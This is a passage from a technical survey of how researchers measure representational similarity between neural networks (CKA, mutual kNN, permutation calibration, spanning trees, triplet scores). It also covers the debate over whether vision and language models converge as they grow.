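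The correction helped most with text. The researchers further trained copies of one language model, each on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian, and expected the copies trained on text least like English to differ most from the original. The rank correlation between expected and measured similarity was −0.36 for CKA and 0.92 for corrected CKA, but the test covered only four languages. The correction hardly changed how well CKA predicted which networks have similar accuracy on corrupted images (0.139 before and 0.145 after).

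Whether the similarity of the inputs is a nuisance depends on the question. The two random networks do place the same images close together, and a CKA of 0.99 describes that correctly. The score is misleading only when used as evidence of what networks have learned. The method of Cui and colleagues assumes that a layer's kernel matrix can be split into a part from the inputs and a remainder, which they concede may not hold in deep layers. It is also not obvious how to apply the method to images and captions, since these have no single matrix of raw similarities.

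### Does a ranking of models carry over to other images?

Similarity scores change with the dataset, but this would matter less if the same pairs of models always came out as the most similar. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested whether they do, using 64 vision models and 23 image datasets. They computed linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of models on each dataset, then correlated these scores between every two datasets.

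The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so the scores on one dataset account, on average, for a little under 60% of the variation in the scores on another. The paper describes the ordering of model pairs as largely consistent, but concludes that the similarities themselves rarely transfer between datasets. Scores correlated well among datasets of everyday objects, but scores on aircraft photographs, retina scans and tissue slides correlated poorly with those on almost every other dataset.

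The training objective made the largest difference, while architecture and size mattered less. The 20 self-supervised models, which had learned from images without labels, had the most consistent similarities across datasets. The 14 models trained to match images with text were the most similar to one another, but their similarities to the 30 supervised classifiers were the least consistent. Many classifiers were very similar on photographs of pets but much less so on ImageNet. Ciernik and colleagues found the same pattern in six models, one for each combination of the three objectives and two architectures. But models with different objectives often had different training data, which may account for part of the effect.

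They suggest that classifiers and image-text models learn features tied to particular categories, which transfer poorly to images outside those categories. They also mention that self-supervised training tasks vary widely. That variation alone could produce the result, because a correlation tends to be higher when the scores are more spread out, and image-text models all score within a narrow, high range.

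The dataset also determined whether models with similar representations had similar accuracy. They usually did on single-topic datasets such as flowers or pets. On ImageNet the link was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar representations. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds for some datasets but not others. Huh and colleagues had compared 78 vision models on one collection of scenes.

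### Typical images and common words

Agreement also varies between inputs within one dataset. In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026) rotated the representations of many models to fit a common average, then measured how closely the models' vectors for each image agreed. Agreement was high for clear, typical examples of a category and low for cluttered or ambiguous photographs. Mostly the same images scored high among convolutional networks and among transformers. The scores among untrained networks were mostly unrelated to these, so this agreement comes from training, unlike the agreement that Cui and colleagues removed. Saha and colleagues did not test CKA or mutual kNN in this way, but a set of clear, typical photographs would probably raise those scores too.

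A word's frequency in ordinary text has a similar effect. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compared language models with text embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for uses such as search. They computed mutual kNN on groups of 500 words, moving from common words to rarer ones. The drop in agreement roughly followed $1/\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is word frequency. The error of an average depends on the number of samples in the same way, so they attribute the drop to noise from rarer words appearing less often in the training data. The trend remained when they used only nouns or only single-token words, but it was somewhat weaker between two language models.

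When researchers group their inputs before comparing representations, the choice of groups also affects the result. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, used representational similarity analysis to compare 27 representations of speech with the acoustic layout of vowels in 15 languages. Each row was the average over all recordings of one vowel category, and phoneticians disagree about which categories to recognise. Pre-trained speech models matched the acoustic layout better than simple spectral features did, by 0.0545. Choosing different vowels, with their number fixed, moved this gap by 0.146 on average, while going from 5 to 28 vowels moved it by only 0.005. Such choices changed the ranking of languages but not that of models. A large effect is not surprising with so few rows, since five vowels give only ten distances. Results from a set of 10,000 photographs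 should be less sensitive to any single choice.

### Structures unlike the training data

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* directly tests what happens when inputs differ from the training data. It compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Many are interatomic potentials, which use the positions of atoms in a structure to predict its energy and the forces on them. Others read molecules as strings of characters in SMILES notation, or proteins as amino acid sequences. Three are general language models. The researchers took vectors from the last hidden layer for 50,000 structures per dataset and computed CKNNA with $k = 25$, the information imbalance, the intrinsic dimension, and the distance correlation, which compares all pairwise distances.

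The main result also depends on the inputs. On QM9, a collection of small organic molecules, models that read strings agreed with interatomic potentials more closely than language models had agreed with vision models. But the molecules in QM9 are all close to their most stable shape, so the string largely determines the positions of the atoms, which is how the researchers explain the agreement. Distorted molecules would be a harder test, because one string can describe many shapes. The input format also affected general language models, which agreed with the chemical string models when given SMILES strings but produced representations close to noise when given lists of atomic coordinates for the same kind of molecules.

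The main comparison is between two large datasets, OMat24 and OMol25. Most of the interatomic potentials had been trained on inorganic materials, which make up OMat24, but not on the large and varied molecules in OMol25.

| | Materials (OMat24) | Molecules (OMol25) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to most potentials' training data | yes | no |
| Errors in predicted energy | smaller | larger |
| CKNNA between models | higher | lower |
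| Distance correlation between models | lower | higher |
| Information imbalance | often high in both directions | mostly low in both directions |
| Models resemble those with the same | training data | architecture |

On the materials, models with lower energy error had higher CKNNA with the most accurate model. Weak models' representations differed from the best model's and from one another, so these models seem to have failed in different ways. On the molecules, nearly all models performed poorly but had similar representations. The researchers describe this as a collapse onto a shared representation that lacks important chemical information. If they are right, high agreement on unfamiliar inputs means that the models are missing the same information.

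CKNNA and the information imbalance give opposite results here because CKNNA counts only the 25 nearest neighbours, while the imbalance stays low even if a point's nearest neighbour in one model ranks 500th of 50,000 in the other. The models apparently place the molecules in similar broad groups but give them different nearest neighbours.

Two models can have a low information imbalance in both directions even if both fail to represent the same important property. Suppose structures differ in two independent properties, $x$ and $y$, with equal Gaussian spread. Two models that represent only $x$ have an imbalance near 0 in both directions, and so do two models that represent both properties. Comparing the models with a reference that contains both $x$ and $y$ reveals the difference, because the reference predicts a model that represents only $x$ much better than that model predicts the reference.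 The reference can be a better model or a set of measured properties. It must vary in ways that matter for the task, since irrelevant dimensions cause the same asymmetry.

The study uses energy errors as its outside standard, and they suggest that the models lack information about the molecules. The intrinsic dimension was about ten for both datasets, which does not suggest a collapse. Some of the agreement could also have a simpler explanation, similar to the one from Cui and colleagues. OMol25 mixes organic molecules, biomolecules, electrolytes and metal complexes, and models that register which elements are present would tend to group these in similar ways. Applying the regression correction with a count of each element as the raw input could test this.

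The same difficulty affects the study's explanation of why MACE-OFF was an exception on QM9. More accurate models generally agreed more with Orb V3, the most accurate one, but MACE-OFF was accurate and dissimilar. The researchers conclude that MACE-OFF learned a representation that generalises less well, and Orb V3 does perform much better on a broader set of molecules. But MACE-OFF was trained on small molecules, while Orb V3 and most of the others were trained on materials. MACE-OFF may differ from them partly because QM9 resembles its training data.

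### Centring, unit length and clipping

Researchers also process the vectors before they compute a score, and they do so in different ways:

| Study | Processing before the score |
|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | subtract the average vector, scale the whole table to a fixed size |
| Huh and colleagues | cut off values above the 95th percentile, scale each vector to length 1 |
| Ciernik and colleagues | scale each vector to length 1 |
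| *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* | scale each vector so that its largest entry is 1 |
| Bangachev and colleagues | scale to length 1, with and without centring first |

Bangachev and colleagues measured the effect of centring on 30 representations from 24 vision, language and image-text models, using samples of 1,000 captioned photographs. Centring raised mutual kNN with $k = 10$ for every pair of representations, with plotted differences of up to about 0.06. That is large compared with 0.16, the highest agreement between vision and language that Huh and colleagues reported. Centring does not change the chance baseline of mutual kNN, so the rise does not come from a higher baseline. In further tests by Bangachev and colleagues, scores also rose for nearly all pairs on two other datasets and with other measures, including CKA and debiased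 CKA.

Centring alone changes no distances, but it can change which vectors are nearest neighbours if they are then scaled to length 1, because scaling keeps only each vector's direction from the origin. For example, suppose four inputs p, q, r and s have the vectors (10, 1), (10, 3), (10, −0.5) and (10, −3.5). The nearest neighbour of p by angle is r, about 9° away, while q is about 11° away. After subtracting the average vector, (10, 0), p and q point in the same direction and r points the opposite way, so the nearest neighbour of p is now q.

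Bangachev and colleagues interpret the average as a bias specific to each model, so that removing it exposes what the models share. This is plausible, but the average also depends on the evaluation set. Adding inputs shifts the average and can change which of the original inputs count as neighbours.

Scaling to length 1 removes each input's distance from the origin or, after centring, from the average. In the five-point example, a, b and c lie below the average in both representations, and d and e lie above it. Centring and scaling therefore turn both sets of positions into −1, −1, −1, 1 and 1, and linear CKA rises from 0.92 to 1. The effect is much weaker with hundreds of dimensions. Scaling limits the influence of the dominant images that distorted CKA in earlier work, but it also hides the network's unusually strong response to them.

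Clipping reduces the influence of single units with extreme values. If one of 768 units has an activation of 100 and the rest are around 1, that unit accounts for 93% of the squared length of the vector. Clipping it at 2 reduces its share to 0.5%. Centring would also remove the value if it were the same for every input, but not if it varied. Unlike centring and scaling to length 1, clipping depends on the axes, because a rotation could spread the extreme value over many units. Scaling by the largest entry has the same drawback, so a score computed after either step can change when the representation is rotated, even if the score's formula is invariant to rotation.

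### What to state with a score

According to Khaous and Wisniewski, researchers almost never report how they chose and grouped their inputs. A report of a similarity score should give:

- the source and number of the inputs, how the researchers selected and grouped them, and the format in which each model received them
- whether the inputs resemble each model's training data, and how well the models perform on them
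- the layers, the pooling and every processing step, in order
- the exact formula, with its number of neighbours or bandwidth
- the same score for untrained networks of the same designs
- the same score on a different kind of evaluation set.

The last item is necessary because, as Khaous and Wisniewski found, one cannot recognise a misleading selection without recomputing the result on another.

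## Early 2026: correcting scores for chance, width and depth

Most of the evidence for convergence comes from comparing small models with large ones. If a score rises with model size even when two models' representations are unrelated, such a comparison can't distinguish real convergence from a flaw in the score. Gröger and colleagues argue that this happens for two reasons. Larger models have wider layers, which raise the CKA score expected by chance. They also usually have more layers, so the maximum score across layers is taken from a larger set and tends to be higher by chance. The researchers proposed permutation calibration to correct for both effects, then repeated the comparison of vision and language models used to support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

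### How width and depth raise a score

Murphy and colleagues had already shown that standard CKA approaches 1 for unrelated data when units far outnumber inputs. Gröger and colleagues prove that the same happens when two representations do share something. They take two Gaussian representations of width $d$ with part of their signal in common. If the number of inputs stays fixed and the width grows, CKA approaches 1 however weak the common signal is. In this setting the score is about

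$$\frac{r + d/n}{1 + d/n}$$

where $r$ is the CKA one would find with unlimited inputs. Suppose $r$ is 0.25 and there are 1,024 inputs. CKA is then about 0.29 with 64 dimensions and 0.85 with 4,096. Mutual kNN does not have this problem, because its baseline of $k/(n-1)$ is the same at any width.

The effect also appears in real networks. Gröger and colleagues took two families of vision transformers, each with similar training but several widths, and compared models within each family on the WIT-1024 images. The CKA score that a pair of models could reach with shuffled inputs rose with their combined width (correlation 0.88).

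Depth matters because researchers often report the layer maximum. Two models with $L_A$ and $L_B$ layers have $M = L_A L_B$ layer pairs. Suppose that for unrelated models each pair's score varies around a baseline $\mu$ with a spread of $\sigma$, and that large deviations are no more common than in a normal distribution. The chance that at least one of the $M$ scores exceeds $\mu$ by $t$ is then at most

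$$M \exp\left(-\frac{t^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This limit drops below 1 only when $t$ exceeds $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log M}$, so the expected maximum can be above the baseline by an amount of order $\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$. The argument does not require the layers to be independent. The expected maximum can be up to about $3.5\sigma$ above the baseline for two models with 12 layers each, and up to about $3.9\sigma$ for models with 24 and 32 layers.

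How much this matters depends on $\sigma$. For mutual kNN with $k = 10$ on 1,024 inputs, $\sigma$ is only about 0.001, so searching 768 layer pairs raises the expected score of unrelated models from 0.010 to 0.014 at most. That is far below the 0.16 that Huh and colleagues reported. On their project page, Gröger and colleagues give a CKA example with 128 inputs in which unrelated representations score 0.83. Width contributes 0.67 of this score and depth contributes 0.16. The depth figure is an upper limit from the formula, so the rise in real networks may be much smaller.

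### Permutation calibration

Permutation calibration estimates what a score would be by chance for the two representations at hand, instead of deriving it from a formula. For one pair of layers, the procedure is:

1. Compute the observed score $s$.
2. Shuffle the rows of one table, so that each input is paired with a random other one, and compute the score again. Repeat this $K$ times.
3. Put the observed score and the $K$ shuffled scores in order, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold $\tau$. With 200 shuffles there are 201 scores, and $\tau$ is the 191st.
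4. Subtract the threshold and rescale, so that a perfect score remains 1:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

If the two representations are unrelated, the observed score is equally likely to take any place in the order, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. This holds for any score and any number of inputs, but it assumes the inputs are interchangeable. If the evaluation set contains groups, such as several captions of one photograph, the shuffling has to preserve them.

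For example, suppose two layers have a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50. The calibrated score is 0.10/0.50, or 0.20. A mutual kNN of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.012 has a calibrated score of 0.148/0.988, or 0.15. Calibration lowers this CKA by two thirds but hardly changes the mutual kNN. If a larger model had a CKA of 0.64 and a threshold of 0.55, its calibrated score would also be 0.20, and the apparent rise with size would disappear.

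The Gaussian example shows why the last step divides as well as subtracts. With 4,096 dimensions, the baseline is about 0.80 and the raw score is 0.85. Subtracting the baseline leaves only 0.05. Dividing that by 0.20, the difference between the maximum score of 1 and the baseline, recovers the true value of 0.25. In practice the result is slightly lower, because the threshold is higher than the average shuffled score.

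In simulations, Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA, which removes the same bias with a formula. Calibration also works for scores that have no such formula. It takes little extra computation for CKA and mutual kNN, since shuffling the inputs only rearranges an already computed kernel matrix or list of neighbours. With 200 shuffles, it added 20 milliseconds per layer pair for CKA on an older graphics card.

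Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that calibration can't correct for a poor choice of inputs. For example, it doesn't remove the agreement between random networks that Cui and colleagues traced to similarities among the images.

### Calibrating the layer maximum

When researchers report the highest score across layer pairs, the threshold must also come from maxima. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same shuffle for all of its layers, then recompute the score for every layer pair and keep the highest. They repeat this to get $K$ maxima and apply steps 3 and 4 as before, with the observed maximum in place of $s$.

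Using one shuffle for all layers preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers of the same model. With a separate shuffle for each layer, the scores would vary more independently, and their maximum would usually be higher than the real search could produce by chance. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum underestimates the effect of chance. In simulations with unrelated models of 2 to 128 layers, this still gave deeper models higher scores, while calibrating the maximum itself did not. You and colleagues later adopted the procedure for all the alignment measures in their experiments.

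### WIT-1024 with calibrated scores

Gröger and colleagues compared 12 language models with 17 vision models on WIT-1024, which gives 204 pairs. They used the same model families and pooling as Huh and colleagues, and also took the maximum over layers. The layers had between 0.19 and 8 times as many dimensions as there were inputs, so some of the chance baselines could be high.

For each score, they calculated its correlation with the language model's rank in capability, before and after calibration:

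| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual kNN, $k = 10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual kNN, $k = 100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, $k = 10$ | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Cycle-kNN, $k = 10$ | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The trend remained in the neighbour-based scores but largely or entirely disappeared in the versions of CKA. On a smaller set of pairs with DINOv2, the correlation for a score based on the Procrustes distance also fell, from 0.89 to 0.39.

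These correlations measure how regularly a score rises with capability, not how high it is or how far it rises. All 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance with both kinds of measure, so vision and language models agree to some extent about the full set of similarities. But the evidence that this agreement increases with language model capability largely disappeared.

The researchers also varied the scale of the comparison. Mutual kNN remained well above chance for every $k$ from 10 to 100, but its rise with model size was clearest at $k = 10$, about 1% of the inputs. With Gaussian CKA at the narrowest bandwidth, most pairs' agreement was indistinguishable from chance. The researchers conclude that the models agree about which inputs are neighbours but not about how far apart those neighbours are. The narrow-bandwidth result is weak evidence for this because the raw scores were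 close to 1, as they are for almost any two representations when the bandwidth is too small.

### From images to video

To test the result on other data, Gröger and colleagues compared the same language models with VideoMAE, a family of video models in four sizes, on 1,024 captioned videos. Calibrated CKA was much lower than raw CKA and did not rise with the size of the language model. Mutual kNN rose with language model size for the two larger video models but stayed limited for the two smaller ones. Further training the video models to recognise actions also increased the overlap between their nearest neighbours and those of the language models.

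From these results they proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which is that networks with different training objectives, data and types of input converge on shared local neighbourhoods. For example, a vision model and a language model may both place apples near pears but differ in how far apart they place some kinds of object. The name refers to Plato's student Aristotle, who looked for universals in what particular things have in common rather than in a separate realm of ideal forms.

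The new hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one, because global convergence would imply local convergence but not the reverse. Gröger and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out global convergence in larger or different models. They argue that the local claim is easier to test, because one can fix the number of neighbours and inputs and check whether the agreement exceeds chance.

### Which baseline calibration subtracts

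In October 2026, Shi and colleagues argued that calibrating the maximum score over layer pairs can remove or reverse a trend. The chance baseline of CKA differs between layers because their effective dimensions differ. When the inputs are shuffled, the highest score nearly always comes from the layer pair with the highest baseline. The calibration threshold is therefore close to that baseline, even if the observed maximum comes from a different pair. For mutual kNN, every layer pair has the same baseline, so calibration subtracts about the same amount everywhere and can't reverse a clear trend.

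In the BLOOMZ family of language models, the highest baseline usually came from the first two layers, while most observed maxima came from close to the last layer. From the smallest model to the largest, the average maximum rose from 0.336 to 0.384 and the threshold from 0.135 to 0.184, so the difference between them stayed at about 0.20. The thresholds for the layer pairs that produced the maxima were lower, between 0.107 and 0.121.

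Shi and colleagues repeated the analysis for four language model families and the same 17 vision models. For each vision model, they calculated the rank correlation between CKA and language model size, then averaged the 17 results. A value of 1 means CKA always rises with size, and −1 means it always falls.

| Family | Maximum, raw | Maximum, calibrated | Middle layer, calibrated | Last layer, calibrated |
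|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ (0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters) | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1 (7 to 30 billion) | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA (3 to 13 billion) | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Pythia (0.07 to 6.9 billion) | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Calibration removed most or all of the trend in the layer maximum for BLOOMZ and OpenLLaMA and reversed it for LLaMA-1. But at a fixed depth, calibrated CKA rose with size in every family. Calibration changed the mutual kNN trends by at most 0.03.

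The explanation could be tested by making predictions, because the baselines depend only on features of the individual models. For LLaMA-1, Shi and colleagues calculated the highest baselines before computing any score between the new language models and the vision models. The measured thresholds were typically 0.002 higher than these baselines. From 7 to 30 billion parameters, the threshold rose by 0.033 but the observed maximum rose by only 0.014, so the calibrated score fell. For Pythia, they predicted that calibration would lower the trend by at least 0.10, but it did not. The raw score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of model size, compared with 0.006 for the threshold.

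Their measurements also suggest that the number of layer pairs matters little for CKA in real networks. Under shuffling, the average maximum was only 0.00006 higher than the average score of the layer pair with the highest baseline. Simulations with independent layers exaggerate the effect of the number of pairs, because neighbouring layers of a real network vary together. Width seems to matter mainly through the effective dimension. When Shi and colleagues reduced every model to 128 dimensions, the trend in above-chance CKA at the middle and last layers of BLOOMZ hardly changed.

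### Is there still a trend in CKA?

The loss of the trend in BLOOMZ is largely due to the mismatch between layers. When Shi and colleagues subtracted the threshold of the layer pair that produced each maximum, the trend returned to 0.76. Calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum gave 0.80.

The reversal in LLaMA-1 has a different cause. The highest baselines and the observed maxima both came from late layers, at roughly 80 to 90% of the depth. Subtracting the threshold of the layer pair that produced the maximum still gave a trend of −0.91. Calibrating each layer pair first gave −0.88, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that the trend would remain positive. Debiased CKA, whose baseline is zero in every layer, also had a negative trend of −0.38 at the layer maximum without calibration. In LLaMA-1, agreement beyond chance therefore seems not to have grown at the best-matching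 layers, although it grew at the middle and last layers. The evidence is weak because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each have only three sizes. Three sizes have six possible orders, so even a perfect trend has a one-in-six probability of arising by chance.

One result supports the contrast that Gröger and colleagues drew between CKA and neighbour scores. When Shi and colleagues compared vision models of increasing size at the last layer, mutual kNN rose (trend 0.71) but CKA above chance did not (trend −0.04). Calibrating a layer maximum can't explain this difference, because the comparison didn't use one. The vision layers' own baselines may have grown faster than their scores, but Shi and colleagues did not test this.

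The trends at fixed depth also depend on how researchers process the vectors. When Shi and colleagues used the same processing as Huh and colleagues, which includes a cut-off for extreme values, CKA above chance at the middle layer of BLOOMZ had a trend of 0.70 and mutual kNN had a trend of 0.84. Without the cut-off, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92. A rise in neighbour agreement can therefore also disappear for a reason unrelated to calibration.

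The two studies also disagree about the size of the original effect. Shi and colleagues computed the same correlation as Gröger and colleagues over 187 pairs. It fell from 0.50 to 0.40 for linear CKA and stayed at 0.51 for mutual kNN, but the difference between these two changes was not clearly distinguishable from zero. For debiased CKA, it moved only from 0.37 to 0.36, whereas Gröger and colleagues had reported a drop from 0.65 to −0.01. Such a large drop is surprising for a score with a baseline of zero, and Shi and colleagues could not explain it.

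Gröger and colleagues' warning about raw CKA still holds, because its maximum across layers can rise with model size just because the baseline rises. But at the middle and last layers, debiased CKA also rose with size in all four families, with trends between 0.50 and 1.00, so their results do not show that vision and language models have stopped converging in their full kernels.

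## Autumn 2026: whether models share neighbours only or distances too

Gröger and colleagues had concluded that vision and language models increasingly share neighbours but not distances, because after calibration mutual kNN still rose with model size and CKA largely did not. In September 2026, You and colleagues pointed out that mutual kNN is local and depends only on which points are neighbours, while CKA is global and depends on distances. Comparing the two scores therefore can't show which of these differences explains why their trends differ.

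They separated the two possibilities with four scores:

| | Which inputs are related | Also how far apart they are |
|---|---|---|
| Local | mutual kNN | mutual kNN, weighted by agreement on distance |
| Global | spanning-tree overlap | spanning-tree overlap, weighted by agreement on distance |

### A global counterpart to neighbour sets

A minimum spanning tree is the set of $n-1$ links that connects all $n$ inputs with the smallest total length. One way to build it is to go through the pairs from closest to most distant, adding a link whenever it joins two groups that are still separate. In the five-point example, the tree for A has the links a–b, b–c, c–d and d–e, and the tree for B has a–c, b–c, b–d and d–e. The trees share two of their four links, so the overlap is 0.5.

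The tree is global because it must connect all the inputs, although individual links can be short. If the inputs form two distant clusters, each input's near neighbours may all lie in its own cluster, but the tree always includes a link across the gap. If we shuffle one model's inputs, each link has a $2/n$ chance of matching a link in the other model's tree, or about 0.002 for 1,024 inputs.

To bring in distance, You and colleagues give each shared neighbour or shared link the weight

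$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde d^A_{ij} - \log \tilde d^B_{ij}|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\tilde d_{ij}$ is the distance between $i$ and $j$ divided by the 90th percentile of all distances in that representation. The tolerance $\tau$ sets how closely the two distances must match. If they differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at $\tau = 1$, 0.39 at $\tau = 0.1$ and less than 0.0001 at $\tau = 0.01$. The neighbours and links themselves stay the same throughout, so only the demand on distance changes.

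### Results on 204 pairs of models

You et al. followed the set-up of Gröger et al., with 204 pairs of vision and language models on WIT-1024 and a calibrated layer maximum, and set $k$ to 10. Without the distance weights, both scores were significantly above chance for all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size. Across the pairs, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. They concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to global structure.

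They then made the distance requirement stricter. In the table, the trend is the average rank correlation between model size and weighted mutual kNN within a model family.

| Tolerance $\tau$ | Neighbour score retained | Tree score retained | Trend with language model size | Trend with vision model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demand | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
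| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.23% | 0.29 | 0.36 |

The local and global scores fell almost in parallel, so they depended much more on the distance requirement than on the scale of the comparison. You et al. found similar results when they used cosine similarity instead of distance, estimated distances along a curved surface, or compared language models with video models.

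The fall in the scores is weak evidence that the models disagree about distance, because any mismatch lowers the weights further as $\tau$ shrinks. An exponential distribution with mean 0.16 for the absolute difference between the two models' log distances reproduces the first three steps. It gives an average weight of $\tau/(\tau + 0.16)$, or 86%, 38% and 5.9%. For half of the shared neighbours, the two models' distances would then be within about 12% of each other, so the drop to 5.8% is compatible with rough agreement on distance. Such agreement may not mean much, though, since near neighbours in a high-dimensional space tend to lie at similar distances.

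The weakening trends are better evidence, because multiplying all scores by the same factor would not change a rank correlation. But noise can lower the correlation, and the strictest settings leave very little shared weight to measure. With a mutual kNN of 0.16, two models share about 1,600 neighbours on WIT-1024. The combined weight of these neighbours is about that of one neighbour at $\tau = 0.0001$, but still above 600 at $\tau = 0.1$. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain why the correlation with language model size fell from 0.91 to 0.38 at $\tau = 0.1$. The correlation with vision model size hardly changed, so the loss of convergence at this moderate tolerance appears mainly with language model size.

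### Every spanning tree contains the nearest neighbours

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues questioned whether the spanning tree is a separate, global test. They showed that it always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. If a tree lacked one of these links, adding it would create a loop, and removing the loop's other, longer link at that input would give a shorter tree. Nearest-neighbour links make up at least half of the tree, and all of it in both representations of the five-point example.

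Shi and colleagues measured the effect on 136 pairs of vision and language models with 2,047 inputs. Nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared, but they also made up about 85% of each language model's tree, so a random selection of links from that tree would have contained nearly the same share. Because the tree consists mostly of nearest-neighbour links, both scores largely count shared near neighbours, and the correlation of 0.968 is unsurprising.

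The remaining links, or bridges, connect groups that the nearest-neighbour links leave separate. The overlap between two models' bridges was above chance in 93% of pairs at the middle layer and in all pairs at the last. Two models shared only about 5 bridges on average at the middle layer and 11 at the last. In the BLOOMZ family, the trend in bridge overlap with model size was −0.16 at the middle layer and 0.57 at the last, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Vision and language models therefore share some structure beyond nearest neighbours, but there is no clear evidence that this shared structure grows with model size.

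### From neighbour sets to full distances

Shi and colleagues place the competing claims in an order of strength. Their unit is a criterion, which consists of a relation among the inputs, a tolerance for disagreement, and a procedure that fixes the layers, the processing and the calibration. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that meets it also meets the other. For exact agreement without tied distances, the main relations run from weakest to strongest as follows:

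| Relation that must match | What may still differ |
|---|---|
| Sets of $k$ nearest neighbours | order within each set and beyond it |
| Ranks from each input | comparisons between distances with no common end point |
| Order of all distances | any increasing function of all distances |
| Distances up to a common factor | overall scale |
| All distances | position and rotation |

The order of all distances determines the spanning tree, but each point's ranking of the others does not. For example, the points (0, 0), (2.1, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 1) are near the corners of a rectangle. Their tree contains the two short sides and the upper long side, which has length 2 and is shorter than the lower one. Moving the second point to (1.9, 0) makes the lower side shorter, so it replaces the upper side in the tree. No point's ranking of the others changes, because the two long sides share no end point.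 Conversely, two representations can have the same tree but different neighbour sets. The tree is therefore on a separate branch from the ranks and neighbour sets, and because of such branches Shi and colleagues call the whole arrangement a lattice.

The theory behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is at the top of this order, because its idealised networks agree on all distances. Its main evidence comes from mutual kNN, which is near the bottom. So the studies can reach different conclusions about the same models without contradicting one another.

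The number of inputs matters too. As Shi and colleagues point out, a fixed $k$ covers shorter distances when there are more inputs, so mutual kNN scores from evaluation sets of different sizes are not directly comparable.

### Triplets and quadruplets

Soares and colleagues proposed two scores for the middle of this order. The Triplet Similarity Index (TSI) is the share of triplets in which the same input, $j$ or $l$, is closer to $i$ in both representations. The Quadruplet Similarity Index (QSI) is the share of sets of four different inputs in which the same pair, $(i, j)$ or $(l, m)$, is closer together in both representations.

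In the five-point example, A and B agree on 23 of 30 triplets, so TSI is 0.77. They agree on all 15 comparisons between separate pairs, so QSI is 1. TSI can also be higher than QSI. Soares and colleagues take four points such as 0, 1, 100 and 102 and move the last to 101. Each point's ranking of the others stays the same, so TSI is 1, but the second cluster is no longer wider than the first, and QSI falls to 1/3.

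The neighbour sets for all values of $k$ limit how high TSI can be:

$$\mathrm{TSI} \le \frac{2}{(n-1)(n-2)} \sum_{k=1}^{n-2} k\, m_k$$

where $m_k$ is mutual kNN with $k$ neighbours. For the five points, the limit is (0.2 + 1.6 + 2.8)/6, which equals the actual score of 0.77. Larger neighbour sets have more weight in this sum. With 1,024 inputs, all values of $k$ up to 10 together have only 0.01% of the weight. TSI can therefore be high even when mutual kNN at $k = 10$ is low, and it is mainly a score of coarse structure.

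TSI averages 0.5 for unrelated representations without ties, whatever the number of inputs or dimensions, and about 18,400 random triplets are enough to estimate it to within 0.01 with 95% probability. It is also robust to outliers. When Soares and colleagues moved 2% of the inputs far away in one copy of a representation, TSI between the copies stayed at about 0.94 or higher.

In the same test, CKA, CKNNA and mutual kNN all fell to nearly zero. The drop in mutual kNN is surprising, because mutual kNN should count an outlier like any other input. Soares and colleagues attribute the drop to having chosen neighbours by inner product. A very long vector has a large inner product with many others, so it becomes a hub that displaces their real neighbours. Mutual kNN is therefore robust to outliers only if neighbours are chosen by distance or after scaling the vectors to length 1.

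### One increasing function for all distances

Two representations can have the same order of distances and still have a low CKA. The example below compares representation A with copies of itself in which every distance is replaced by its square root or tenth root. Both functions are increasing, so they preserve the order of distances, and some set of five points in a higher-dimensional space has exactly the new distances. The CKNNA values use the printed formula with full centring.

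| Distances in the copy | Mutual kNN, any $k$ | Information imbalance, both directions | Linear CKA | CKNNA, $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Square root | 1 | 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Tenth root | 1 | 0.4 | 0.68 | −0.17 |

The imbalance of 0.4 is the minimum for five inputs. Taking the tenth root of the distances changes no rank, so it cannot affect either neighbour score. But it compresses distances between 1 and 12 into the range 1 to 1.28, so all five points become almost equally far apart. CKNNA changes too, because it depends on the centred similarities of the neighbours.

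As the distances become closer to equal, CKA for the five points approaches 0.5. Shi and colleagues prove that the limit for a similar family of functions is $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}/(n-1)}$, where PR is the participation ratio of the original representation. With 1,024 inputs and a participation ratio of 20, CKA could fall to 0.14 while every neighbour set, rank and spanning tree stayed the same.

The four main measures compare as follows:

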